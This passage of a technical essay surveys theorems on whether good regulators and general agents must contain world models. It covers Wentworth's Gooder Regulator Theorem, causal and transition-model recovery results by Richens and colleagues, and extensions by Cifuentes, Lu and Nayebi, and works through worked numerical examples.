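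The definition by Virgo and colleagues requires a regulator to avoid even rare failures, but only from starting pairs in R. It does not require the regulator's internal states to carry any information. A regulator can have a positive gap in Ruffini's sense without being reliable or having a model. The doorstop, like the golfer's fixed putter, succeeds under both definitions because the same response is always right.

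## Wentworth's regulator that must be ready for many games

The doorstop and the fixed putter each have a single task. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth considers a regulator that makes an observation, stores some of it, and only then receives an input that selects one of many tasks, or "games". He proves that, under four conditions, the stored part must match the posterior over system states. He reaches this result by changing the 1970 set-up in three steps.

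### An observation instead of the state

Wentworth's regulator receives an observation X instead of the state S, so its policy is p(R|X). X and S have a fixed joint distribution, and X may not fully determine S.

For example, let S be 1 if it will rain tomorrow and 0 if it will stay dry, with equal probabilities. Three instruments each read "rain" or "dry". Each is right with probability 0.75, and their errors are independent. X is the list of the three readings. A "rain" reading is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, so it triples the odds of rain, and a "dry" reading divides them by three. If k of the readings are "rain", the odds of rain are 3^(2k−3) to 1. The eight possible lists therefore give only four values of q, the posterior probability of rain.

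| "Rain" readings (k) | Lists with this count | Probability of this count | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.281 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.281 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.964 |

### Expected utility instead of entropy

The regulator now maximises the expected value of a utility u(Z). After observation x, the expected utility of action r is

Σ P(s|x) u(ψ(r, s))

with the sum over all states s. The regulator's total score is the average of these values over all observations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Each observation adds its own separate term, so the regulator can take the best action for each one without regard to the others. A regulator that minimises entropy can't do this.

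The observation x enters the formula only through P(s|x), so two observations with the same posterior have the same best actions. If two actions tie for best, the regulator could take one after the readings "rain, rain, dry" and the other after "dry, rain, rain", even when both sequences give the same posterior. Wentworth treats this variation as unnecessary complexity, just as Conant and Ashby treat needless randomness. Without such variation, the action is a function of the posterior.

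This still does not require the regulator to contain the posterior. It could use a table that has one entry for each of the eight lists of readings and does not include q. If carrying an umbrella is best whatever the readings, the regulator could ignore the instruments.

### A summary stored before the game is known

In the last step, the regulator's information arrives in two parts:

- The regulator receives X and stores a summary of it, M(X).
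- It then receives Y, which selects the game. Each game y has its own outcome map, Z = ψ_y(R, S).
- It chooses its action from M and Y alone, because it no longer has access to X.

In Wentworth's formula, Y is independent of X and S, so it carries no information about the state. The theorem needs four conditions:

- The regulator achieves the highest possible expected utility.
- X arrives before Y, and only M carries information from X to the decision.
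- M contains as little information as an optimal regulator can manage with.
- The set of games is rich enough. For any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one game in which the best action differs.

It follows that M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′), so summaries and posteriors match one to one. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a later post about the types of agent that selection produces, lists this result as the Gooder Regulator Theorem.

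If two observations x and x′ have different posteriors, then by the richness condition there is a game y in which the best action after x is not the best action after x′. If M(x) and M(x′) were equal, the regulator would have the same information in game y after either observation, so it would act in the same way, or randomise with the same probabilities. It would then do worse than the best in at least one case. An optimal regulator must therefore have M(x) ≠ M(x′).

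For the other direction, suppose that x and x′ have the same posterior but the regulator stores m after x and m′ after x′. By the argument just given, every observation summarised as m or m′ has this posterior. The best action in each game is therefore the same for all of them, so the regulator could store m in place of m′ without losing utility. If m and m′ have probabilities a and b, this change lowers the entropy of M by (a + b) h(a/(a + b)) bits, where h is again the entropy of two outcomes. This contradicts the third condition, that M contains as little information as possible.

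Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best action is unique in every game, and adds that the conclusion also holds without this assumption. If actions can tie, however, the richness condition must be read more strictly, as requiring that for any two different posteriors, some game has no action that is best under both. Otherwise the regulator could take a shared best action in every game and store the same summary for both posteriors.

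### Bets at different prices

Simple bets illustrate the richness condition. In each game, the regulator can buy a contract that costs t and pays 1 if S = 1. The expected gain from buying is q − t, so the regulator should buy if q is above t and decline if q is below it.

If the only price is 0.5, M has to record whether q is above 0.5, which takes at most one bit. With prices of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, M has to record which of ten intervals contains q. This fixes q to within a tenth and takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. M has to determine q itself only if there is a price between every two possible values of q.

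For the three instruments, three well-placed prices are enough.

| Prices on offer | Groups of counts with different summaries | H(M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0–1, 2–3 | 1 bit |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0–1, 2–3 | 1 bit |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 2–3 | 1.49 bits |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.99 bits |

The five prices in the second row require no more storage than the single price in the first, because q is never between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding games to the list requires M to store more only if the new games separate posteriors that the other games do not separate.

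If q could take any value between 0 and 1, no finite list of prices would be rich enough. Wentworth acknowledged in the discussion of his post that the proofs assume finitely many values. He thought taking limits would remove this restriction, given a consistent notion of minimal information. This condition matters because a continuously varying q has infinite entropy, and merging two of its values does not reduce that entropy.

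### How much one game can force

*Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 essay that connects Wentworth's theorem to older work on the value of information, explains why a single game usually requires M to store so little information. If the regulator knows the game in advance, it can choose its action immediately and store only that choice. M then never needs more values than there are actions, however many posteriors there are.

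Wentworth's theorem needs variety in the best responses, which can come from many games or from a single game with enough actions. Suppose the regulator has to announce a probability of rain and is scored by the log loss described earlier. Its expected loss is lowest when it announces q, so every posterior has its own best action.

The essay also proves that for any two different posteriors, over any number of states, some game separates them. Let p and p′ be the posteriors, written as lists of probabilities, and let |p| be the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in p. The game has two actions. In state s, the first has utility p(s)/|p| and the second has utility p′(s)/|p′|. Under p, the first action has expected utility |p|, and the second has |p| times the cosine of the angle between the lists. Two different lists of probabilities never point in the same direction, so the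 cosine is below 1 and the first action is better. Under p′, the second action is better for the same reason.

In the room whose sensor has a light, the posterior probabilities of cold, mild and hot weather are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 when the light is on, and 0.15, 0.6 and 0.25 when it is off. The first action has the higher expected utility when the light is on (0.91 against 0.29), and the second has the higher expected utility when it is off (0.67 against 0.22). A set of games that includes every utility function is therefore always rich enough.

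### What the summary is a model of

M represents beliefs about the state on one occasion. It changes only when X changes, so it carries no information about anything that is the same on every occasion, such as p(S), a game's outcome map, or the rules for how the system changes. The mechanism that turns M and Y into an action has to suit these facts, but the theorem does not require the regulator to represent them. If X is today's weather and S is tomorrow's, M is in effect a forecast, and it need not include the rule that links the two days.

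A designer could include an unknown fact in S, such as the accuracy of an instrument. With a rich enough set of games, M would then have to record whatever X revealed about it.

Wentworth concluded that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", apart from some freedom in how M encodes it. *Natural Abstraction* argues that this goes too far, because M on its own is only a label. In the rain example, M can be the count k. If each instrument were right with probability 0.9, k would still be the best summary, but two "rain" readings would give q = 0.9 instead of 0.75. The count alone therefore doesn't determine q, but the count and the regulator's behaviour together do. After two "rain" readings, one regulator buys at any price up to 0.75 and the other at any price up to 0.9.

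According to the essay, the regulator as a whole must therefore hold the posterior, and the numbers can be built in from the start. This seems right. M still counts as a stored belief in the sense given earlier, which requires only that something inside the regulator differ whenever the posterior differs.

### Variety and the storage limit

The richness condition ensures that M contains at least as much information as the posterior, but only the storage limit prevents the regulator from keeping more. With unlimited storage, the regulator could keep the full list of readings and put off all inference until it received the game. For the three instruments, the list has an entropy of 2.88 bits and the count has 1.99. The difference is the order of the readings, which no game depends on. A regulator that keeps everything resembles the identity map, which Wentworth refused to accept as a model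 in the 1970 theorem.

The storage limit alone removes every detail that does not affect the action. With a single price of 0.5, M keeps one bit. In a task like the doorstop's, where one response is always right, M keeps no information and is constant. If neither condition applies, M must determine a best action, but the designer can choose how much else it holds.

The delay between X and Y also matters, because if both arrived together, the regulator could act immediately and store nothing. An observer who saw it play every game after each observation could still use its choices to tell its posteriors apart, but no particular part of the regulator would have to correspond to them.

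### Rare games, rare states and near-optimal play

Success is still an average here, taken over observations, states and games. But to maximise the average exactly, the regulator must play as well as possible in every game that can occur, after every observation that can occur, however rare, because each of these cases contributes to the average. A game with probability zero imposes no requirement, so if nobody ever offers the contract at 0.9, M can treat two and three "rain" readings alike.

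The proof does not cover a regulator that is only nearly optimal. If prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, the best possible average gain is 0.2. A regulator that stores the same summary for two and three "rain" readings does best to decline the contract at 0.9 after both. This lowers its average gain by about 0.005, or 2.3 percent, and it needs only 1.49 bits instead of 1.99. The loss would be smaller if a price of 0.9 came up less often.

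If the games are varied enough, the state distribution has less influence on the regulator than in the 1970 theorem. Two observations have the same posterior exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every state in the support of p(S), whatever probabilities p(S) gives those states. So when the games include every utility function, the observations that M must distinguish depend on p(S) only through its support. *Natural Abstraction* notes that rescaling the utilities in each state can offset any change in that state's probability.

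With a fixed list of games, the probabilities matter again. If only one day in a hundred were wet, three "rain" readings would give q = 0.21 and two would give q = 0.03. With prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the regulator would then only have to distinguish a count of three from the rest.

The effect on rare states is clearest in the earlier example of the hot-weather alarm, where one day in a million is hot and the alarm is usually false. To minimise entropy, the unit had to ignore the alarm. To maximise expected utility, it should also ignore the alarm, unless failing to cool on a hot day is more than about 100 times as bad as cooling needlessly on a mild one. If that is true in even one game with positive probability, M must record whether the alarm sounded. A state with zero probability has a posterior of zero after every observation, so M never contains any information about it.

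### Harwood's version for minimal entropy

Wentworth was not sure whether his second step would still work with minimal entropy. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proved that it does. Harwood's version also allows the outcome to be random even when the state and action are known, so a conditional distribution P(Z|S, R) replaces the outcome map.

The earlier concavity argument covers the regulator's action after a single observation, and Harwood uses a similar one for pairs of observations. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, but the regulator takes action r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes after either observation, so this policy has the same effect as tossing a biased coin to choose between r₁ and r₂. If r₁ and r₂ have different outcome distributions, the regulator could reach a lower entropy by taking r₁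 after both observations, or by taking r₂ after both. If their distributions are the same, using two actions adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes the same action after both observations, so its action is a function of the posterior.

The converse of the theorem does not hold. Harwood acknowledges that in some set-ups a good regulator responds to every observation the same way. These set-ups have no second input or stored summary, so different posteriors need not affect anything in the regulator differently.

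Harwood described the 1970 theorem as behavioural and not structural, and the same description applies to his own version and to Wentworth's second step. He raised the point because of the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, which he called the agent-like structure problem.

He did not extend the remark to Wentworth's version with M and Y, which does restrict something inside the regulator. But Wentworth assumed this internal structure when he required all information about X to pass through M. The theorem determines which observations M distinguishes, but not how the regulator computes M, and it cannot show that a regulator designed differently has such a bottleneck.

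### Neural networks

In the discussion of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, readers considered whether the theorem applies to neural networks. One proposed that the training data are X, the network's weights are M, and the images it later has to classify are the new input. These images must be new, because a training process that had them in advance could store the answers without learning anything about the system.

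Another reader pictured a component inside the network that compresses X and keeps it until Y arrives. This reader doubted that training would fully meet the richness condition, because the examples might not be diverse enough for every change in the posterior to call for different behaviour. Even if they were, the network might take a long time to work through them. It would then store only the information that had affected its performance so far. The reader still thought very complex, open-ended tasks could come close enough to the condition for a network to build and use an internal model of its environment.

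Wentworth replied that this account was basically correct. He cautioned that anyone applying the theorem would first have to decide which parts of a network count as the regulator, the summary and the two inputs, but he expected this to be possible for most architectures.

The betting example supports the reader's view that partial variety forces a partial record, since a short list of prices forces M to keep only a coarse record of q. The rest of the argument is weaker because it relies on networks that are close to optimal, while the theorem covers only exact optima. It also needs training to minimize the stored information, which the theorem assumes without proving. Wentworth described the theorem as a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment as well as its input-output behaviour.

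## Agents that must do well on every goal or in every environment

Wentworth's theorem covers only regulators that maximise an average exactly. More recent theorems allow the agent some regret, meaning a gap between the best achievable performance and its own, but they limit the regret separately for each goal or environment in a stated family. Because the regret isn't averaged over a distribution of goals or environments, an agent can't make up for failing on one by doing well on the others.

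### Changes to the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a family of changes to a single environment. The environment consists of variables, such as air pressure and rain, some of which affect others. A change, or intervention, sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its value by some rule. A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred and makes one decision.

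The agent's decisions under these mixtures can reveal a probability. Suppose it rains with probability 0.8, and the agent gains 1 if it carries an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one. An intervention keeps the day dry with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the chance of rain is 0.8(1 − q). An optimal agent stops carrying the umbrella when this chance falls to one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who finds this switching point can calculate the original probability of rain as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

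Interventions also separate causes from correlations. Low barometer readings usually precede rain, but forcing a barometer to read low does not cause rain. An agent that copes with this intervention must stop relying on the barometer.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, the optimal decisions under every mixture determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. The model includes which variables affect which and the probabilities involved. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each mixture, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of a payoff but not its average.

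Because interventions can set a variable to any of its values, the family includes conditions that never occur in the unchanged environment. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, although *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to decisions that do. Richens and Everitt rightly call their result "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem", but it also requires far more of the agent than the 1970 theorem does.

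### Goals with several steps

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probability p of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never changes. The agent sees the state, knows the goal and follows a deterministic policy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

A simple goal requires the agent to reach one of a set of acceptable states, or take one of a set of acceptable actions, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. A composite goal requires the agent to complete any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

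The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible probability of success)

If the best possible robot would succeed with probability 0.8, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

### Recovering a transition probability

Suppose a room has an unreliable heater. When the agent switches it on in a cold room, the room warms up with probability p = 0.3, but an observer doesn't know this number. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

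- heat first, and then warm the room on at most k of the next N attempts;
- idle first, and then warm the room on more than k of the next N attempts.

In each attempt, the agent waits until the room is cold, switches on the heater and sees whether the room warms up. It cannot influence the result, but its first action commits it to one alternative. If X is the number of successes in N attempts, one alternative succeeds with probability at most P(X ≤ k) and the other with probability at most P(X > k).

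The table gives these probabilities for ten attempts. The last column shows how large δ must be before the agent may make the worse choice.

| k | P(X ≤ k) | P(X > k) | Better first action | δ that allows the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Idle | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Idle | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Heat | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Heat | 0.82 |

The observer raises k from 0 until the agent first chooses to heat, and calls that value k\*. An optimal agent switches at 3, which gives the estimate k\*/N = 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.4 may switch at 2 or 3, so the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. The threshold k works like the price in Wentworth's betting games, where a rich enough set of prices distinguished between the agent's possible beliefs.

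To bound the error, Richens and colleagues note that if the agent switches at k\*, then P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then implies that k\* is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of Np. N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, so the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

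With 100 attempts, the depth is 201. If p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/180), or about 0.048. If δ is 0.9 instead, this bound rises to 0.145, but making the goals nine times as deep brings it back to 0.048. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not show that the agent plans with a model. A stored table with the right first action for every goal would pass the same test.

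The transition model also contains less information than the causal model of Richens and Everitt. If pressure and rain change at the same step, the transition probabilities generally don't determine which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound does not limit the error for goals of depth 1, which concern only the state immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues call an agent that pursues only such goals myopic, and they prove that no other procedure would do better for it.

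A myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. It heats the room if heating works with probability 0.3 and idling with probability 0.1, and it does the same if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. An optimal myopic agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value of p between 0 and 1.

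Wentworth's bets also involved a single decision, but there the agent compared an uncertain event with a fixed price, whereas a myopic goal only requires it to compare actions with one another.

### Rare states and rare transitions

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is "communicating", which means that some finite sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. In a finite environment of this kind, an agent that keeps trying reaches any given state with probability 1, and a goal of reaching it "eventually" has no deadline. A goal can therefore require the agent to reach a state a hundred times and act well there, even if the agent would otherwise visit it once in a million steps.

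This assumption avoids the problem of states that never occur by excluding them. If hot weather is impossible, it can't be one of the environment's states, so the theorem implies nothing about what the agent would do in it. The theorem also doesn't apply if the house can burn down and no sequence of actions can rebuild it. Many of the states that a designer most wants to avoid are irreversible.

Rare transitions cause a different problem, because the bound limits the absolute error, not the error relative to p. Suppose the heater blows a fuse once in a thousand uses. With a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. Even an optimal agent would give an estimate of 0, since 100 attempts will probably pass without a blown fuse. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a positive failure rate or a limited depth need not learn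 every low-probability transition.

The standard applies to every goal, so the goals need no weights, but success on each goal is still a probability. Suppose that one run in 200 includes a power cut, and that the agent fails whenever it does. If the goal is to warm the room, a δ of 0.01 allows these failures. The agent would miss the bound on the goal "wait for a power cut, then warm the room", because every run of that goal includes a power cut. The standard is therefore worst-case over goals but average-case over the chance events within each goal. It is also relative to the best possible agent, so if that agent succeeds with probability 0.02, an agent with δ = 0.1 needs only 0.018.

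### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see the state.

For random policies, the observer looks for the value of k at which the more probable first action changes. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best chance of success, and the observer could learn nothing about p from its choices. With 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

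The same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals, which refer to true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random therefore eventually completes every attempt, though it may not be able to tell that it has. Only the first choice, between "at most k" and "more than k", requires knowledge of p. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that couldn't tell states apart could be optimal without knowing p. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

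Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. Each goal gives the agent a choice between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. In the heater example, a single success has probability 0.3, while three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. If δ is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n with longer runs.

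### Two environments and one shared state

In the theorems above, the agent knows which environment it is in or has only one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that knows its goal but must infer the environment from experience. It chooses actions based on the goal and a memory M, a summary of its history.

Suppose two environments share a state in which some goal calls for different actions. The theorem uses four quantities:

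- ρ is the least probability with which a near-optimal policy reaches the shared state at a given time t.
- γᵗ is the discount at that time, since later rewards count for less.
- g is the value gap, the least that a wrong action there costs.
- ε is the regret that the agent may have on any goal in any environment.

If the agent takes a wrong action in the shared state with probability w, it loses at least ργᵗgw on average. This loss can't exceed ε, so w is at most η = ε/(ργᵗg). Each environment has its own value of η, written η₁ and η₂, because the agent may reach the state at a different time in each.

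With ρ = 0.5, γᵗ = 0.9, g = 0.2 and ε = 0.009 in both environments, η is 0.009/0.09 = 0.1. The agent must therefore choose an action that suits the first environment at least 90 percent of the time in that environment, and at most 10 percent of the time in the other. The goal and the current state are the same in both, so the difference must come from the agent's memory.

Total variation measures how far apart two distributions are, as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of values. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that the distributions of M in the two environments, given that the agent has reached the shared state, differ in total variation by at least

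1 − η₁ − η₂

which is 0.8 here. The bound weakens as the shared state becomes rarer.

| Probability of reaching the state (ρ) | Largest probability of a wrong action (η) | Least difference between memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.1 or less, the theorem no longer requires any difference. For a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand runs, the bound would stay at 0.8 only if the agent's regret were below 0.000018. Requiring low regret in every environment doesn't help, because the state is rare within each one. A wider range of goals would help if the agent reached the state more often when pursuing one of them.

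The theorem requires the memory to distinguish two environments, but not to describe either of them. Another theorem in the paper recovers local transition probabilities from the memory, but it assumes that the memory is already sufficient to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals. Low regret on the original goals doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds.

The paper tests these ideas in a small grid with a corridor that forks into an upper and a lower arm. The goal is the end of one arm, and in half the runs the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The agent isn't told about the swap, and nothing in the corridor reveals it. Each type of agent trained for 5,000 runs, with eight random seeds.

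| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told about the swap | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, told about the swap | 0.78 |

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the environment from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance. On later visits, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 for the agents with memory, which had tried an arm by then, and 0.50 for the agent without memory.

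These results show that the agents with memory stored the relevant fact once they could learn it. They don't test the numerical bound, which compares the agent with the best policy for each environment separately. That policy takes the right action on the first visit, when an agent that has seen only the corridor can't know which action is right, so no single agent can have regret low enough for the theorem to apply in this grid. The theorem also doesn't explain why the agent without memory did worse than the 50 percent it could have achieved by guessing. The paper attributes this to conflicting signals during training.

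### Agents that fail on some goals

One objection to these theorems is that no real agent does reasonably well on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this objection precise in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state, and prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen because small disadvantages compound. For example, an agent with 90 percent of the best possible chance of success at one step has less than 1 percent of the best possible chance on a goal that repeats the step 44 times.

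This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires the bound only up to a chosen depth. But it weakens their remark that deep enough goals yield an arbitrarily accurate model for any δ below 1. That remark assumes δ stays fixed as the depth n grows, whereas for an imperfect agent of this kind, δ has to approach 1.

Richens and colleagues reply that their proof doesn't use every goal. Estimating one transition probability takes only about one goal per attempt. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 100 attempts for each would require about 200,000 goals. That is still a lot, but Cifuentes notes that the number of all possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth.

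Lu and colleagues demand still less of the agent by certifying one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals that depend only on that transition, and bound the error by a term in 1/n plus a term in δ. In their grid-world test with n = 100, this bound was 0.67 percent, compared with 5.31 percent from the earlier theorem. The term in δ does not shrink as n grows, so the improvement depends on a low failure rate. Certification also requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it is limited to simulators and other well-measured environments.

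In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent found near-optimal routes to them. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. An agent can evidently be reliable in one part of its environment and not in another, and a single failure rate for all goals does not show this difference.

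In their other reply, Richens and colleagues experimented with agents that break the bound. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and planned with those estimates. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then applied a simplified version of their algorithm, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures and uses only the agent's choices.

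The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

However much experience they had, the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model from the more experienced agents, whose average regret was low. The model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4 percent.

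The experiment supports the claim that an observer can recover a model from an agent that sometimes fails completely. It is weaker evidence that competence requires a model, because the researchers built one into every agent they tested. The average error can also be low even when the errors in a few transitions, including the rare ones, are large.

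## Agents that must do well on average over many tasks

Both Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes limit an agent's regret on every goal in a family, so their theorems may not apply to an agent that fails badly on a single goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi limits only the average regret over a distribution of tasks. This is an average-case criterion, like the 1970 criterion, but with probabilities over tasks as well as states.

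### From regret to wrong bets

Nayebi turns every prediction into a bet with two sides, one of which wins exactly when the other loses. The margin m is the distance between a side's chance of winning and one half, so the better side wins with probability ½ + m. The agent may choose at random, and v is the probability that it takes the worse side. Its chance of winning is then ½ + m − 2mv. Its regret r is the fraction of the best possible chance that it gives up:

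r = 1 − (½ + m − 2mv)/(½ + m) = v × 4m/(1 + 2m)

Suppose the better side wins 70 percent of the time and the agent picks the worse side 10 percent of the time. The agent then wins 66 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, and its regret is 0.057.

The factor 4m/(1 + 2m) grows with the margin m, so if the margin is at least γ, the factor is at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and v ≤ r/c(γ). The table shows how large v can be when the regret on a single bet is 0.01.

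| Margin (γ) | Chances of the two sides | c(γ) | Largest probability of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.039 | 0.255 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.182 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.571 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.011 |

A wrong choice on a nearly even bet costs so little that low regret hardly restricts the agent there.

### Recovering the transition model

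When the agent can see the state, Nayebi uses the same kind of goal as in the heater example, where the first action commits the agent to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes" in N attempts. The environment must be finite, unchanging and communicating, with at least two actions, and the choice of action must affect some transition. Nayebi draws the state, action, next state and threshold k uniformly at random, and the agent's average regret over these draws must be at most δ.

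To estimate a transition probability p, an observer adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over all thresholds k, subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts, N. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" at every threshold below the median number of successes, so the sum equals the median. If a heater works with probability 0.3, the median in 100 attempts is 30 and the estimate is (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295.

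A suboptimal agent changes the sum at each threshold by at most its probability of a wrong choice there. Thresholds near the median are almost even bets, and the agent may get all of them wrong. But by Chebyshev's inequality there are only about 2t√(Np(1 − p)) of them, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). At the remaining thresholds the margin is at least γ, so the regret limits the wrong choices. Averaged over all transitions, the error in the estimates is at most

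t/√N + δ/c(γ) + a term proportional to 1/N

The bound holds for any γ between 0 and ½. With γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.21 for 100 attempts and 0.033 for 10,000. With a single attempt, the first term alone is at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Nayebi links this to the constant policies that satisfy the 1970 theorem and can be good enough for immediate control.

Unlike the first and last terms, δ/c(γ) does not shrink as N grows. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can take the wrong side of every bet on one transition in a hundred. If an environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, the agent may be completely wrong about 20 of them, and the average regret does not reveal which ones. An agent that always tosses a fair coin has an average regret of just under one half, and the observer's estimate is 0.5 for every transition.

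The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes a given action, but they do not determine what would have happened if it had acted differently. In Nayebi's example, a fair coin determines the next state in one environment, while in another, one of the agent's two actions reverses the coin's effect. Each next state has probability ½ in both environments, whatever the agent does. But given the result of one action, the other action would have led to the same result in the first environment and the opposite result in the second. Even perfect performance on these goals would not show which environment the agent is in.

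### When the agent sees only observations

Cifuentes's agents could not see the state, but their goals referred to it. Nayebi uses tests that refer only to observations. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a "yes". For example, a test could be whether the sensor will read "warm" after the heater runs for two steps. The agent reports yes or no before the actions are taken, and the report does not affect the environment. The agent's history and the test are both drawn at random, and the average regret is again at most δ.

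Let q be the probability that the evaluation draws a history and test with a margin of at least γ. Among these draws, the agent's average probability of taking the worse side is at most

δ/(q × c(γ))

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, this is 0.035 if half of the draws have such a margin. If fewer than 1.75 percent have one, the formula gives a number above 1 and so imposes no limit.

A large q is not enough by itself. If "yes" is the better answer on 99 percent of draws, an agent that always answers "yes" has an average regret of at most 0.01 without predicting anything. Nayebi compares this to the original theorem's problem with constant policies, and rules it out by assuming that clear "yes" cases and clear "no" cases each have at least some minimum probability. This assumption matters in practice only if that minimum is large compared with the regret.

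We can't always infer the underlying probabilities from an agent's answers to these tests, even when the answers are optimal. Suppose a hidden state determines whether a sensor will read 0 forever or 1 forever, and the chance of 0 is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. The better side of every even bet is the same in both environments, so the agent only needs to know that 0 is more likely.

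To recover the probabilities, Nayebi adds bets at several thresholds, which work like the prices in Wentworth's games. In each, the agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ now limits the average regret over these new bets. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15 when δ is 0.01 and at most 0.067 when δ is 0.001.

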